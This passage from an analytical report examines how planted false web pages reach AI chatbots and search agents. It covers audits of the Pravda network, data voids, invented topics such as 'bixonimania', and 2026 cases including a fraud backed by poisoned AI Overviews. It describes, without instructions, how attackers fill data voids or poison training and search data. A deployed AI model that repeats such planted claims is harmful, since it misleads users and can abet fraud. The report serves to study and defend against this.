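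The chatbots may also have changed between the audits. An informal check published in November 2025 by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both the Truth Social and the Azov claims. The German broadcaster DW, however, describes another experiment in which chatbots confirmed false claims in slightly more than a quarter of 2,100 responses.

Neither audit covers many claims. Alyukov and colleagues asked only 13 questions, 32 times each, so a different choice of questions could have changed the rate considerably. All 34 links to the network came in response to the ten questions about narrow or obscure claims, and almost all were in Copilot's answers. The three questions about widely debunked claims, asked 96 times in total, produced none.

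Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than deliberate "grooming" of language models does. They acknowledge that the two explanations are compatible, since an attacker can fill a void on purpose, but argue that the network republishes material indiscriminately and doesn't concentrate on neglected topics.

### Live search or training data?

False pages can influence an assistant when it searches, or earlier, when a developer includes them in a model's training data. A link to a page is good evidence that the search found it, but a false claim without a link could have come from either route. NewsGuard's audit included two chatbots that don't cite sources. Neither audit compared the same chatbot with search on and off, which would have helped to distinguish the two routes.

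This also weakens Alyukov and colleagues' argument that grooming would have produced links to the network across all kinds of questions. A model that had absorbed a false claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything. The low rate of support for the claims is better evidence against a strong training effect.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the Pravda network. Developers train models on Wikipedia and assistants search it, so one bad reference there could affect an assistant's answers through both training and search.

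The experiments with invented topics are easier to interpret. Both teams first checked that the assistants had no information about the topics, and the assistants began citing the new pages within days or weeks. Live search is by far the most likely explanation, especially where an answer linked to the page.

An invented eye condition called "bixonimania" is a more ambiguous case. Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues described it in fake preprints (papers posted before peer review), one of which stated that "this entire paper is made up". According to ThePrint, the major chatbots were treating the condition as real within weeks, by mid-April 2024. Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000. The short delay suggests that the chatbots used live search, although ThePrint attributes the answers to training data.

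Futurism reports that ChatGPT later told the journal *Nature* that the condition was probably made up, but called it real a few days afterwards. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at providing accurate medical information. By the time ChatGPT gave these answers, other researchers had cited the fake preprints and news of the hoax had spread, so we can't tell from the answers how information about the condition reached ChatGPT.

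### Reported cases from 2026

Several reports from 2026 describe false pages influencing Google's AI answers or other AI search tools outside controlled experiments:

- Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes how a real company's fictional website fed Google's AI answers and nearly misled him while he was finishing an investigation.
- Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI case against an Oregon man who allegedly posed as an American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women, with false AI Overviews supporting the story.
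- Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, reports that Reddit users invented a story in which JD Vance bit Donald Trump and gave him rabies. They supported it with fake posts, screenshots and a sham website, and AI search tools repeated it.

These cases show that the problem occurs outside experiments and, in the FBI case, may have caused serious harm. We can't tell from them how often it occurs, because reporters write about the false pages that worked and rarely hear of those that no assistant cited.

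### Assistants that search in many steps

Much less is known about agents that search the live web repeatedly before they answer. Neither Liu, Hong and colleagues nor Guerra and colleagues could vary how many searches an assistant made before replying, and each group recorded the reply to a single question. In a test of search agents published in March 2026 and cited by Guerra and colleagues, Salesforce researchers put the poisoned documents into a controlled search corpus, so they also skipped publication and indexing.

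In Korn's laboratory experiment, a claimed update misled an agent about half as often as a basic system, but the corpus contained plenty of genuine evidence for the agent to find. In a data void, further searches might return only the same planted page, or other pages by the same attacker that seem to confirm it.
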